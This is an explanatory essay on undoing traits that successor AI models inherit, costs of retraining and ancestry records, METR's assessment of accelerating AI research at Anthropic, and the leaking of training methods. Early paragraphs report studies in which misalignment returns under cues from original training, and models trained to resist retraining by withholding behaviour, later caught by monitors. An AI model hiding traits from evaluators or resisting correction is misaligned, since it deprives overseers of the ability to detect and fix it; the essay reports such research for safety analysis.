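The easiest response to an inherited trait is to train the successor a little more, for example on good answers to the questions it got wrong. Researchers call removing knowledge or behaviour from a trained model *unlearning*. The unwanted behaviour often stops appearing in tests, but it is hard to find out whether it is gone from the model.

Clarke and colleagues describe earlier experiments by Dubiński and others on three standard treatments for misalignment: mixing in harmless data, further training on helpful and harmless answers, and the cheating instruction described above. All three suppressed misalignment on ordinary prompts, but it came back when the prompts contained cues from the original training. Evaluators who don't know the cue could miss the misalignment even after asking a very large number of questions.

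The owl experiments provide an even simpler example. When Vo and colleagues removed Qwen's default system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes each conversation, their tenth-generation students stopped mentioning owls altogether, so testing their behaviour without it would have revealed nothing wrong. But the students' activations, the numbers that a network computes as it processes a prompt, still differed from the original model's on every question, in the direction typical of the teachers that favoured owls. When the researchers shifted the original model's activations by the same difference, it began to mention owls.

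Reinforcement learning is also limited because it can only discourage behaviour that a model shows during training. According to the April digest, researchers built models that resisted retraining by keeping certain behaviour out of their attempts. The models needed special training to do this, and they were caught both by monitors and by a test that added random noise to their weights, so the result is not yet a reason to think that ordinary models can do the same.

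Even a successful correction might not last. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, AI agents used further training to reduce several kinds of misbehaviour. Anthropic cautions that its evaluations are only proxies for real-world misalignment. It also did not test whether the improvements survived extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which frontier models often go through afterwards.

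Developers can make removal easier by planning for it. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a method that confines dangerous knowledge to a small part of a model's weights during training, so that engineers can delete that part later. This could work well for a known subject such as biological weapons. It is less useful for inherited traits, because developers would have to anticipate the trait before training the model.

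Looking inside the model is more promising than testing behaviour alone. Vo and colleagues could find the trait in their student models because they could compare them with the original model and knew to ask about animals. A company that has kept an ancestor model without the trait could make similar comparisons, although it would have to guess which subjects to examine. Storing the faulty teacher securely would also help, because investigators could then check whether a successor had shifted towards it. For minor traits, further training and good tests are probably enough. If the trait might lead to sabotage, the company would be safer training a replacement without the suspect data.

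### The cost of training a replacement

Suppose that the original training run used 10^26 operations and that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. The calculation is short:

- The run takes 10^26 / (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours.
- On 100,000 chips, it takes about 694 hours, or 29 days.
- At $2 per chip-hour, it costs about $140 million.

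Many models would cost less to replace. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations. That figure includes reinforcement learning, as backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform*. Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish said that many used far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). At 10^25 operations, the same calculation gives three days and $14 million. But a commenter on backslashN's post guessed that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26.

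If the suspect data was all used only in post-training, engineers can restart from the pretrained checkpoint and avoid the cost of repeating pretraining. If post-training used 30% of the computing power, repeating it would take about nine days and $42 million.

Besides paying for computing power, the company has to replace the data that the faulty model wrote, repeat its grading, review the code and test the new model. If the company still has the settings from the first run, it can skip most of the experiments that led to them; otherwise, it may have to repeat months of research. Meanwhile, its chips cannot train anything else, and competitors continue their own work. Even so, a leading company could manage all this once. After the September incident, OpenAI chose to start a new run rather than resume training the affected model.

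Retraining is also easier to justify to others than unlearning. A company can use its records to support its claim that the new model never saw the suspect data. If it instead claims that further training erased a trait, it has only the weaker evidence that the model passed a set of tests.

### Records of model ancestry

A company can undo what a successor inherited from a faulty model as long as it still has a clean ancestor and a full record of the data and code it has used since. A *clean ancestor* is a checkpoint from before the fault appeared that was not trained on anything the faulty model produced. The record has to link every piece of generated data to the exact version of the model that wrote, graded or filtered it. It should include the data that filters rejected, because the company cannot correct a biased filter from the accepted data alone.

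Keeping such a record costs little compared with a training run. If a company stores 10 trillion tokens of training data at four bytes each, the data takes up 40 terabytes. Storing it costs $800 a month at a typical cloud price of two cents per gigabyte per month, and a one-terabyte checkpoint adds $20. Logs of reinforcement learning could be many times larger and still cost far less than $140 million. Labelling the data properly is harder, because thousands of agents may write to the same datasets.

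Thieves could steal old checkpoints, so a sensible compromise is to keep one clean ancestor per generation, encrypted and offline, and delete the rest. A model two generations old is also a less attractive target than the newest one.

If the record is missing, investigators can recover some of it from the models. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) reports that student models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters reproduced their teacher's characteristic sentence patterns more than those of other candidate teachers. A company might be able to use this method to identify which model taught another. The method would not identify which examples caused a particular trait, and it would probably work less well if all the candidates came from the same company and wrote alike.

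Each new generation makes it harder to go back. Imagine that a fault in model A passes to model B, which writes data for model C. To remove A's influence from C, the company has to train a clean B first and let it write new data before it can train C. Suppose also that every run uses 10^26 operations on 100,000 chips, and that the company has a 90% chance of keeping a complete record of any one generation:

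| Generations to rebuild | Computing time | Computing cost | Chance that every record is complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 days | $140 million | 90% |
| 3 | 87 days | $420 million | 73% |
| 5 | 145 days | $690 million | 59% |

These figures assume that each model has only one parent. In practice, one model may write a successor's training data, another may grade its answers and a third may write its training code. If every model depends on three earlier ones, it can have up to 27 ancestors three generations back, and a gap in the record of any of them could hide the source of a fault. Some ancestors may also belong to other companies, because text collected from the web increasingly includes their models' output.

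Instead of rebuilding every generation, a company could train a new C directly on data from the last clean ancestor. This needs only one run, but C then learns from an older and weaker teacher, and the difference grows with each generation. The company must also be able to understand its own records. Clymer and colleagues recommend that developers fully understand how their systems are trained and tested, even when AI agents do most of the work, and not rely on AI systems to judge safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust them. After several generations, the most capable auditor available may be a descendant of the model under suspicion. A model from before the fault would be more trustworthy but less likely to understand what its successors had written.

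## Faster research once models do part of it

A model can shape its successor without writing any training data, by helping researchers find a better training method. The successor is then more capable and can help them find the next method sooner. AI researchers call this feedback loop *recursive self-improvement*. It can run even when every model in the chain behaves well, so clean training data and good records of each model's ancestry do not slow it.

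### How the loop works

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the loop into three stages:

1. A more capable model does more research work, or does it better.
2. That work, combined with computing power for experiments, adds up to more research overall.
3. More research produces a more capable model, which starts the loop again.

Anthropic regularly tests internally how much faster each new model can make some training code run. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview could make it run about 52 times as fast, according to Tom's Hardware. With faster code, engineers can run more experiments on the same chips. They also try ideas they would once have skipped. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports one Anthropic researcher's account that people used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two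 to program.

How far these gains compound depends on how much further improvement each one produces. Suppose a 10% improvement in a model leads to another improvement r times as large, which leads to another r times as large as that, and so on. If r is less than 1, the gains shrink each round and add up to 10%/(1 − r), which is 20% when r is 0.5 and 100% when r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the gains never shrink, and improvement continues until something runs out, such as chips or good ideas.

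### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence about the loop comes from METR, which published its assessment of Anthropic on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR employees worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the analysis. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's records of their scores.

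Their main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared the growth of this score before and after October 2025:

| Estimate | Growth relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative ways of analysing the same data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
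| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also had to assume how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, and most of the alternative assumptions it tried fitted the data about equally well. The range from 1.1 to 2.9 therefore better reflects the overall uncertainty. The figure is lower with all developers included, which METR says may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

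METR's overall judgement also draws on evidence besides benchmarks. It compares the pace in October 2026 with the pace between March 2024 and October 2025, and it applies only to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that a program or a language model can grade. Most of the team, but not all, agreed on a figure of about two.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, a figure it calls a guess. If progress is now exactly twice as fast as before, that share means AI alone would have made it 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the figure, and one of them named hiring as probably the biggest factor.

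For now, AI mostly helps people do research. METR reported that AI working alone could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said the redacted information was confidential and could speed up other developers. That is a respectable reason, but the public has to take METR's word for the most important parts of the argument.

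METR disclosed some other weaknesses. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

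### Why doubled progress takes much more than doubled productivity

In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence because people voted with emoji reactions on Slack. Even a twelvefold gain in personal speed could be compatible with models improving only twice as fast.

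Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Models improve partly because companies train them with more computing power and partly because researchers find better methods, which get more out of the same chips. Let c be the growth rate of training compute and s the growth rate from better methods, so that total progress is s + c. If c stays the same, doubling the total means raising s to 2(s + c) − c, or 2s + c. That is 2 + c/s times its old value:

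- If methods and training compute used to contribute equally, methods have to improve 3 times as fast.
- If methods used to contribute twice as much as training compute, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

Better methods also depend on computing power to test ideas, not just on researchers' labour. Cotra uses a simple model in which the two matter equally, and the rate of progress in methods is proportional to √(labour × research compute). If research compute stays the same, making progress 2.5 times faster takes about 6 times the labour (2.5²), and making it 3 times faster takes 9 times the labour. By the same formulas, a company that doubled its researchers' productivity would improve its methods 41% faster. If methods and training compute had previously contributed equally to its models' progress, the models would improve only 21% faster overall.

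Allowing for more uncertainty, Cotra estimates that AI at first had to multiply labour by about four to nine to double progress. She thinks the multiple may have to be about ten today, because a year of fast progress has used up the easier discoveries. She compares this tenfold increase to researchers living through ten days for every day outside. Hiring ten times as many people would help less, because they would have to coordinate.

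Her estimate is close to the staff's own figure of 12, but both are uncertain enough that the agreement could be luck. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, and the median respondent reported producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value with AI, though METR warned that people have trouble answering such questions accurately. Kwa (2026), also of METR, concluded from Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code that coding agents alone had made its researchers more than twice as productive. That assumes the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examined an earlier claim by Anthropic and considered even a fourfold gain very unlikely.

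### Anthropic's threshold and its history in 2026

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has a capability threshold for this kind of acceleration. Since July 2026, as Cotra summarises it, the company has met the threshold when both of these conditions hold:

1. Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to AI research.
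2. The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating that research, rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

The first condition is met if Anthropic either measures doubled progress or concludes from other evidence that it is coming. Doubling its engineers' output would not be enough. The exact wording matters because meeting the threshold leads to further safeguards.

The policy was worded differently earlier in the year. *Autonomy Threat Models*, an online summary of Anthropic's risk assessments, describes the underlying concern as AI that could "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of large, top-tier research teams. Including dramatic acceleration is important because a company could reach that point while people were still doing much of the research.

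Anthropic's February 2026 risk report concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR agreed, but only because of other evidence, such as its own tests of Opus 4.6. METR thought the report's argument overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before it was fully automated. It also criticised Anthropic's staff survey for having too few respondents and answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR recommended that the company report leading indicators, meaning measurements that change before the benchmark trend does.

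By August, Anthropic had such indicators. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company said publicly that month that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The private version of the same report was less definite. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below a twofold acceleration, and that the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. Still, it considered it "plausible" that the true figure was more than twofold. METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold acceleration.

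The public wording, "not yet by a factor of 2", was defensible but gave readers the wrong impression. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, far smaller than the error in any estimate of this kind. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's finding that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". In its separate review of that report, METR called it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had crossed the threshold.

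In early November, shortly before METR published, Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Because the threshold includes expected progress, Anthropic had already met it if it expected progress to double soon and thought AI was plausibly the reason. The wording makes sense only if Anthropic considered a doubling possible without quite expecting it, or still doubted that AI was the cause.

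Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. There are two reasons for some doubt. First, METR compared recent progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, but the policy refers to the fastest rate Anthropic had sustained. If 2024 and most of 2025 were a slow stretch for the company, which METR considers possible, progress may be less than twice as fast as its earlier best. Second, AI's own contribution may be closer to 1.8 times than 2. But the second condition requires only that AI is plausibly the cause, and 80% seems enough for that. Since Anthropic can meet the first condition by expecting a doubling, it would have been reasonable to treat the threshold as met in August.

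### Why acceleration shows up late

An acceleration shows up in benchmark trends only after the research that caused it. Researchers have to discover better methods, engineers have to train a model with them, and evaluators have to test it. Even then, one good score could be luck, so analysts need results from several more models to tell whether the trend has changed.

Suppose an index normally rises by one point a month and research becomes twice as fast at the start of January. New methods take three months to reach a finished model, so the index starts rising by two points a month in April. If individual models often score up to four points above or below the trend by chance, nobody can be confident of a change until August. By then the company has done seven months of research at double speed, equal to 14 months at the old pace.

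The public waited longer to learn of the change at Anthropic, which METR dates to October 2025 and reported 13 months later. METR estimates that Anthropic's models improved as much on benchmarks in the year to October 2026 as in the previous two years.

Tests of a single model reveal little about how quickly the next one will arrive. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not establish an upper limit to its abilities. METR judged the results "consistent with" a "roughly on-trend" advance. That judgement could be right, because the trend itself may already have become steeper.

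Outsiders are also at a disadvantage because they rarely see scores for internal models. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a single jump at Mythos, with progress otherwise continuing at its old rate, could explain the results from public models alone. That explanation no longer fits once the unreleased models are included, and the estimated acceleration rises from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR could include those models because Anthropic told it when each became available to most employees. Without such dates, outsiders would have to wait for a public release, which might never happen.

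Progress is also getting harder to measure. Anthropic said in August that its clearest evaluations no longer registered gains because models had reached the top of the scale. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found the abilities relevant to AI research increasingly hard to measure. As research speeds up, more progress happens during each month that the speed-up goes undetected.

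Leading indicators, such as the share of research that agents lead, can give an earlier warning, but they are also easier to misread, as the difference between a twelvefold increase in personal speed and a doubling of progress shows. Anthropic's threshold lets the company act on what it expects, and this is therefore one of the threshold's best features, provided the company uses it. Fixed precautions, such as the company's 14-day wait before a new model helps with research, don't depend on detecting acceleration.

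### What could limit the loop

Some sceptics reply that benchmarks measure the wrong things. Understanding AI argues that benchmarks mostly consist of well-defined, easily checked tasks, unlike much real work. METR accepts that the acceleration may be limited to such tasks. In June it gave Mythos 5 an open-ended research task, and the model misjudged which measures of success to focus on and which information mattered most.

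This is a good reason not to assume that AI is improving twice as fast at everything. It is a weaker reason to dismiss the loop, because much of AI research consists of well-specified tasks, such as making training code faster or running an experiment that somebody else designed. Researchers can keep choosing the questions themselves and still get answers much faster.

Human judgement could still become the main limit. Suppose AI makes people 12 times as fast at 80% of their work and no faster at the remaining 20%, such as choosing goals and approving plans. The whole job then takes 0.2 + 0.8/12 = 0.27 times as long, so it goes 3.75 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast AI could not speed it up more than 5 times unless it took over some of the remaining work. This limit holds only while people keep that 20%, and a company in a race has a strong incentive to hand some of it to AI.

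Computing power is a harder limit to overcome because testing ideas still requires experiments. Some economists have argued that extra research labour would make little difference without more chips. Davidson thinks the observed doubling rules out the strongest version of this view, since labour grew faster and computing power did not. He still considers it plausible that a shortage of computing power will slow the loop later. Some methods may also work only in very large models, and researchers could not discover those through small experiments.

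*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) challenges this argument. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train models, but Anthropic also uses computing power for research. If AI made its researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments. Taking this into account, Tadepalli estimates that AI caused less than half of the acceleration.

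His model gives labour slightly more weight than Cotra's does, with progress in methods proportional to labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. To improve methods 2.5 times as fast with no extra research compute, a company needs 5.3 times the labour. If research compute also doubles relative to its old trend, it needs only 3 times the labour.

If Tadepalli is right, the evidence against a computing bottleneck is weaker than Davidson suggests, because chips and labour would have increased together. But Tadepalli infers the extra research compute from Anthropic's incentives, and outsiders lack the figures to confirm it. The extra compute also may not count as a separate cause, since AI's usefulness would be the reason for it.

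A single invention can also speed up progress. Epoch AI, the research group that designed the original index, found that three of the four measures it examined had sped up, apparently because of *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. An invention like that raises the pace for a time without creating a loop. Something similar may have happened at Anthropic in late 2025. METR thinks other factors were important during that period.

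*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the details, so this finding deserves some weight but not full confidence. There is strong evidence that AI now speeds up AI research considerably, but it is not yet clear whether each round of improvement will be larger than the last. Davidson points out that full automation could make progress two to three times as fast even if it doesn't keep accelerating, and he doubts that society could cope with that.

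### What remains after a company withdraws the model

Withdrawing a model from research would slow the pace but not undo the progress the company had already made. If a company progresses at twice its old rate for a year, then returns to the old rate and stays there, it remains a year ahead of where it would have been.

Withdrawing the new model would also leave much of the speed-up in place, because staff would normally go back to the previous model instead of working without AI. Suppose the new model multiplies research labour by ten and its predecessor by five. In Cotra's model, switching back halves the labour, which slows progress in methods by 29%. If methods had been improving 2.5 to 3 times as fast as they once did, they would still improve about twice as fast. The withdrawal would hardly affect the pace unless the company also withdrew any successor with the same abilities.

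Giving up AI help altogether would have a much larger effect. Cutting labour to a tenth would slow progress in methods by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, to between 79% and 95% of its rate before AI help. Progress would be slower than it was then because the easier discoveries have already been made, and staff would face harder problems with only their old tools. A manager considering this step would therefore expect a very large, immediate slowdown.

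A company could slow the loop more gently by giving researchers less computing power for experiments. This limit is easy to reverse, and Tadepalli argues that his estimate supports regulations of this kind. It would also leave existing discoveries and models in place.

People's understanding of their own research is harder to restore than its pace. When agents write the code, run the experiments and summarise the results, staff may know that a method works without knowing why. Chan and Huamani report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September that recursive self-improvement "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". Staff could repeat the most important experiments themselves, but if agents had increased labour tenfold, redoing one month's work unaided would take ten months. Staff could check only a sample, and this would be easier if they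 had kept practising the skills that the agents took over.

A company can slow its own research without anyone's permission, but it may be unwilling to do so alone. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic would slow down or pause only if rival companies at or near the frontier did the same in a way that others could verify. Under that condition, competitors would have to agree to slow down and reveal enough about their internal research to prove that they had.

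## Publishing or leaking research methods

Once other researchers understand a published training method, they can apply it to their own models and teach it to colleagues without returning to the paper. Retracting the paper achieves little, because readers have downloaded it and other work builds on it. A company that proves to its rivals that it has slowed down may also have to show them how its research works, which could help them catch up, and it cannot take that help back.

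Methods are also much smaller than models, so egress limits do little to protect them. At a rate that would take a year to transfer a terabyte of weights, a one-megabyte paper transfers in 32 seconds. Someone who has read the paper can also remember its main idea and leave without taking a file.

### Four kinds of disclosure

Researchers can reveal more or less about a method. They can reveal that something is possible, the general idea behind it, the detailed recipe, or the working code. Nobody has measured systematically how much time each of these saves a competitor. As an illustration, suppose that a strong competitor would need 18 months to discover a method and put it to use unaided:

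| What the competitor learns | Work it can skip | Time it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 18 months |
| That the result is possible, for example from a test score | Finding out whether the goal is realistic | 12 months |
| The general idea | Trying other approaches | 6 months |
| The detailed recipe, with data, settings and failed attempts | Most of the experiments | 2 months |
| Working code | Most of the programming | 2 weeks |

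On these assumptions, having the code saves a strong competitor only about six weeks, because the competitor's own engineers and AI agents can write most of it. An announcement that the method worked, even without any details, saves six months, because managers are then less likely to give up too early and can justify spending more on the problem.

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) examine when publishing AI research helps people who would misuse it more than those who would defend against misuse. They argue that a publication matters most to readers in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. A strong scientific insight therefore helps very capable teams that came close to finding it, while code helps less capable teams and weights help those that cannot afford the training run.

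GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, is a rough check on these figures. In February 2019 OpenAI described how it had built the model but withheld the largest version, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version that August. They had most of the method and took up to six months, which is longer than the table's figures, though a company might have been faster.

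### Reasoning models as a test case

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first widely available reasoning model. Its announcement, *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, showed that a large improvement was possible. The full model solved 74% of the problems in the AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. OpenAI also explained the general idea of using large-scale reinforcement learning to teach a model to reason in writing before it answers. Accuracy kept rising with more training and more time to think.

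OpenAI did not publish the recipe or the code. It also hid the model's raw reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage. Other developers followed quickly anyway:

| Date | Developer and model | Days after o1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek, R1-Lite-Preview | 69 |
| 28 November 2024 | Alibaba, QwQ-32B-Preview | 77 |
| 19 December 2024 | Google, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 98 |
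| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek, R1, and Moonshot AI, Kimi k1.5 | 130 |
| 24 February 2025 | Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 165 |

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, disclosed far more about R1 than OpenAI had about o1. It published the weights and a paper describing the training stages, the reward rules and two failed approaches. R1 scored 79.8% on the same competition, slightly above o1's latest score.

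The core of the recipe is short. The model makes several attempts at a problem whose answer a program can check, and training makes each attempt more or less likely according to its *advantage*, where r is the attempt's reward:

A = (r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose that 4 of 16 attempts are correct, and that a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then strengthens whatever reasoning led to the correct answers. DeepSeek used this method on an experimental version called R1-Zero without first showing it worked examples, and the model's competition score rose from 15.6% to 71%.

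A researcher can learn that rule in a few minutes. Four days after R1 appeared, a team led by Jiayi Pan, a doctoral student at Berkeley, reported that it had reproduced the central effect for less than $30 in a small model that solved number puzzles. Matching R1 was much harder because DeepSeek had not released its training data or code. Hugging Face started an open project to reconstruct them about a week after R1's release.

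### How much the disclosures contributed

OpenAI's announcement of o1 may have prompted other developers to build reasoning models, since five released them within six months. DeepSeek's paper credits o1 with introducing the use of longer reasoning to improve answers. OpenAI's charts also gave rivals a good reason to spend more on this approach.

But much of the method was already public. DeepSeek had published the group-comparison rule in February 2024, seven months before o1. Since 2022, researchers had been training models on successful reasoning that the models themselves had produced. All the leading developers had stronger base models by late 2024, and reinforcement learning works better when a model already solves some of the problems. This could explain why they succeeded at about the same time, even if none had learned much from o1.

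The dates support a large role for independent work. Press reports described an early version of OpenAI's project, then called Q*, in November 2023, ten months before o1. DeepSeek previewed its reasoning model in November 2024, nine months after publishing its rule. The comparison is loose because neither company's project began on the day the public heard of it, but it suggests that o1's announcement is unlikely to have saved DeepSeek a year and probably saved it a few months.

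R1's recipe probably saved the leading companies even less. Google had already released a reasoning model, and Anthropic released one only 35 days after R1, so most of the work on Anthropic's model must have come before R1. Universities and small companies gained much more because they could not have paid for all the failed experiments.

Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, published its paper on Kimi k1.5 on the same day as R1. It had also found that simple rewards for correct answers worked without the elaborate search techniques that many outsiders expected. If DeepSeek had kept its recipe secret, other researchers could have learned much of it from Moonshot. Each company could therefore have justified publishing by pointing to the other. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this kind of reasoning because it lets every group publish on the grounds that another group will. They suggest that researchers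 ask which decision they would want the whole field to make.

Keeping a method secret also gives incomplete protection once customers can use the model. In January 2025, a team including Stanford researchers trained an existing open model on 1,000 questions with reasoning written by Google's model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips and produced a capable reasoning model called s1. Google had not shared its method with the team, but the visible reasoning was enough to transfer much of the skill. OpenAI's decision to hide o1's reasoning was therefore a sensible precaution, although it did not hold rivals back for long.

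### Methods that leave with staff

Companies also lose methods without publishing them. Linwei Ding, a software engineer, joined Google in 2019 and began stealing confidential files three years later, while a young Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him. Prosecutors said the files included information about the hardware and software that let Google's data centres train large AI models, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). In 2023 Ding founded a company in China, and documents indicated plans to copy and upgrade Google's computing platform, according to Business Today (2026).

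A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts, finding too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The theft convictions stood, although the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports.

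On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison. The restitution was nearly $190,000 (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing against the conviction.

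Ding was sentenced more than four years after the thefts began. Punishment may deter other employees, and sanctions may make it harder for Ding's companies to use the files, but neither makes the designs secret again. Google was fortunate that he took plans for a data centre platform, which are of limited use without the chips, the buildings and a large engineering staff. If he had taken a better training rule instead, any team that already trains models could have used it.

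An employee who remembers which experiments failed leaves no trail like Ding's thousands of pages, and the former employer has much less legal recourse. Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, accusing it of hiring away staff and encouraging them to steal secrets, including source code. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026. She wrote that xAI pointed to no misconduct by OpenAI, only to eight employees who had left for OpenAI at around the same time, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026).

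xAI tried again with a complaint about one senior engineer, Xuechen Li. Lin dismissed that version on 15 June, ruling that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal confidential information about its chatbot Grok, or that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have done so. Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) adds that she barred xAI from refiling the case because continuing would be "futile". xAI has also sued a former engineer separately.

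Lin reasoned that asking a new employee to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). This rule is reasonable, since people would otherwise struggle to change jobs. But it also allows a general idea to pass from one company to another in an ordinary interview, and the company that loses it will rarely be able to prove anything.

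A company can use noncompete agreements to try to keep former staff from joining competitors until their knowledge is out of date. California generally refuses to enforce these agreements. In Britain, Google DeepMind has used them to keep some staff from joining rivals for up to a year, Business Insider reported in April 2025. A year is longer than other developers took to catch up with o1. Waiting that long is also hard on employees, who miss a year of work in a fast-moving field.

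### Tighter rules on publication

Google published the design of the *transformer*, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, in 2017. OpenAI used it in the first GPT model a year later. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had since introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. One researcher could not imagine the company releasing the transformer papers today.

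A six-month embargo can cover much of the period in which a secret is valuable, since five developers had followed o1 in slightly less time than that. The company can also easily reverse an embargo by publishing. However, managers could use the same procedure to suppress embarrassing results. According to the Financial Times, staff said the company was also reluctant to share papers that made its Gemini models look worse than competitors' models.

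DeepMind's staff are also fighting restrictions on what they may say. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, November 2026) reported growing frustration in the London office over legally binding limits on speech. Some contracts ban criticism of the company for life. Google replied that it does not apply the ban to former employees and has changed the contracts of new staff, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), but researchers want it to change the old contracts too. A ban on criticism is much harder to defend than an embargo on methods, because a former employee can warn that a company is ignoring a danger without revealing its training methods.

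Anthropic kept the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment of its research pace, and it redacted most of the best evidence. METR had negotiated the right to disclose when Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's conclusions depended on it. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some of the redacted evidence was hard to describe without revealing it.

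In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It relies instead on its embedded evaluators to publish their reasoning. This could considerably narrow the gap in knowledge between the company and a few trusted specialists, but everyone else would still depend on those specialists.

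### The case for openness and the case for secrecy

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that this dependence is a serious problem. She says the science of keeping AI under control is young and has no settled methods for an auditor to apply, so outside scientists should be able to read the evidence and reach their own conclusions. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, nobody can tell whether the investigation was rigorous or friendly. Outsiders also have different incentives from company staff, because they would suffer from a catastrophe but gain much less from faster progress.

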